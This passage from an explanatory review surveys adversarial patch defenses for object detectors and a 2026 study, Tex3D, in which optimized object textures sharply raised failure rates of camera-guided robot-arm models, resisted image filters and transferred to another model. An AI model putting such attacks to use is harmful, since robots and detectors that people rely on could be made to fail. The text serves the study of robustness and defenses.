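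Attackers who know the defense can also design around it. Chiang and colleagues broke local gradient smoothing in 2020, and it failed again when the attack produced smoother patches. PAD held up well, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to a large segmentation model that makes the attack hard to optimize. A better optimization method could remove that advantage. PAD also takes about 30 seconds per picture.

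The benchmark included two certified detectors, ObjectSeeker and DetectorGuard. Against a single patch on YOLOv3, they scored 69.2 and 68.5 percent respectively, well below NutNet's 87.4 percent. These scores were measured against one attack, and the certified recall of both certified detectors is much lower. On these numbers, a defender who expects familiar patches would choose NutNet, but only the certified detectors offer a guarantee against an unknown patch of limited size.

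None of this applies easily to a painted vehicle. The defenses found large patches more easily than small ones, but the detectors did worse with the large ones. Erasing a pattern that covers a whole vehicle would also erase the vehicle. Zheng and colleagues leave patterns printed on clothes or cars to future work.

The closest test on fully textured objects comes from robotics. In *Tex3D*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) attacked models that control a robot arm from a camera picture and a written instruction. They optimized a texture covering an object the robot had to handle, using many views and the whole course of the task. In simulation, the texture raised the failure rate of one model, OpenVLA, from 24.1 to 88.1 percent. Painting the object a plain colour raised failures by at most 8.8 points, so the colour change alone explains little of the effect.

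Chen and colleagues then tried four filters on the camera image: JPEG compression, added noise, median blur and fewer colour levels. The failure rate stayed between 86.6 and 87.3 percent. With 3D-printed objects and a real robot arm, the texture caused failures in about 67 percent of trials, compared with 41 to 51 percent for a flat patch.

Even their weakest textures, which changed each colour value by at most 16 steps out of 255, sharply increased failures, though they were almost invisible. Changing every colour value on the near vehicle by 16 steps would give an L2 length of about 10, more than three times the largest radius quoted above for randomized smoothing.

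The textures also worked on models they were not made for, though less well. One made for OpenVLA caused a newer model, π0.5, to fail in 28 to 37 percent of trials, depending on the type of task, compared with 1 to 6 percent without an attack. Chen and colleagues recommend training on more varied scenes but did not test adversarial training. Their results come from robot arms handling textured objects, so they are only indirect evidence about whether a detector would find a painted vehicle.
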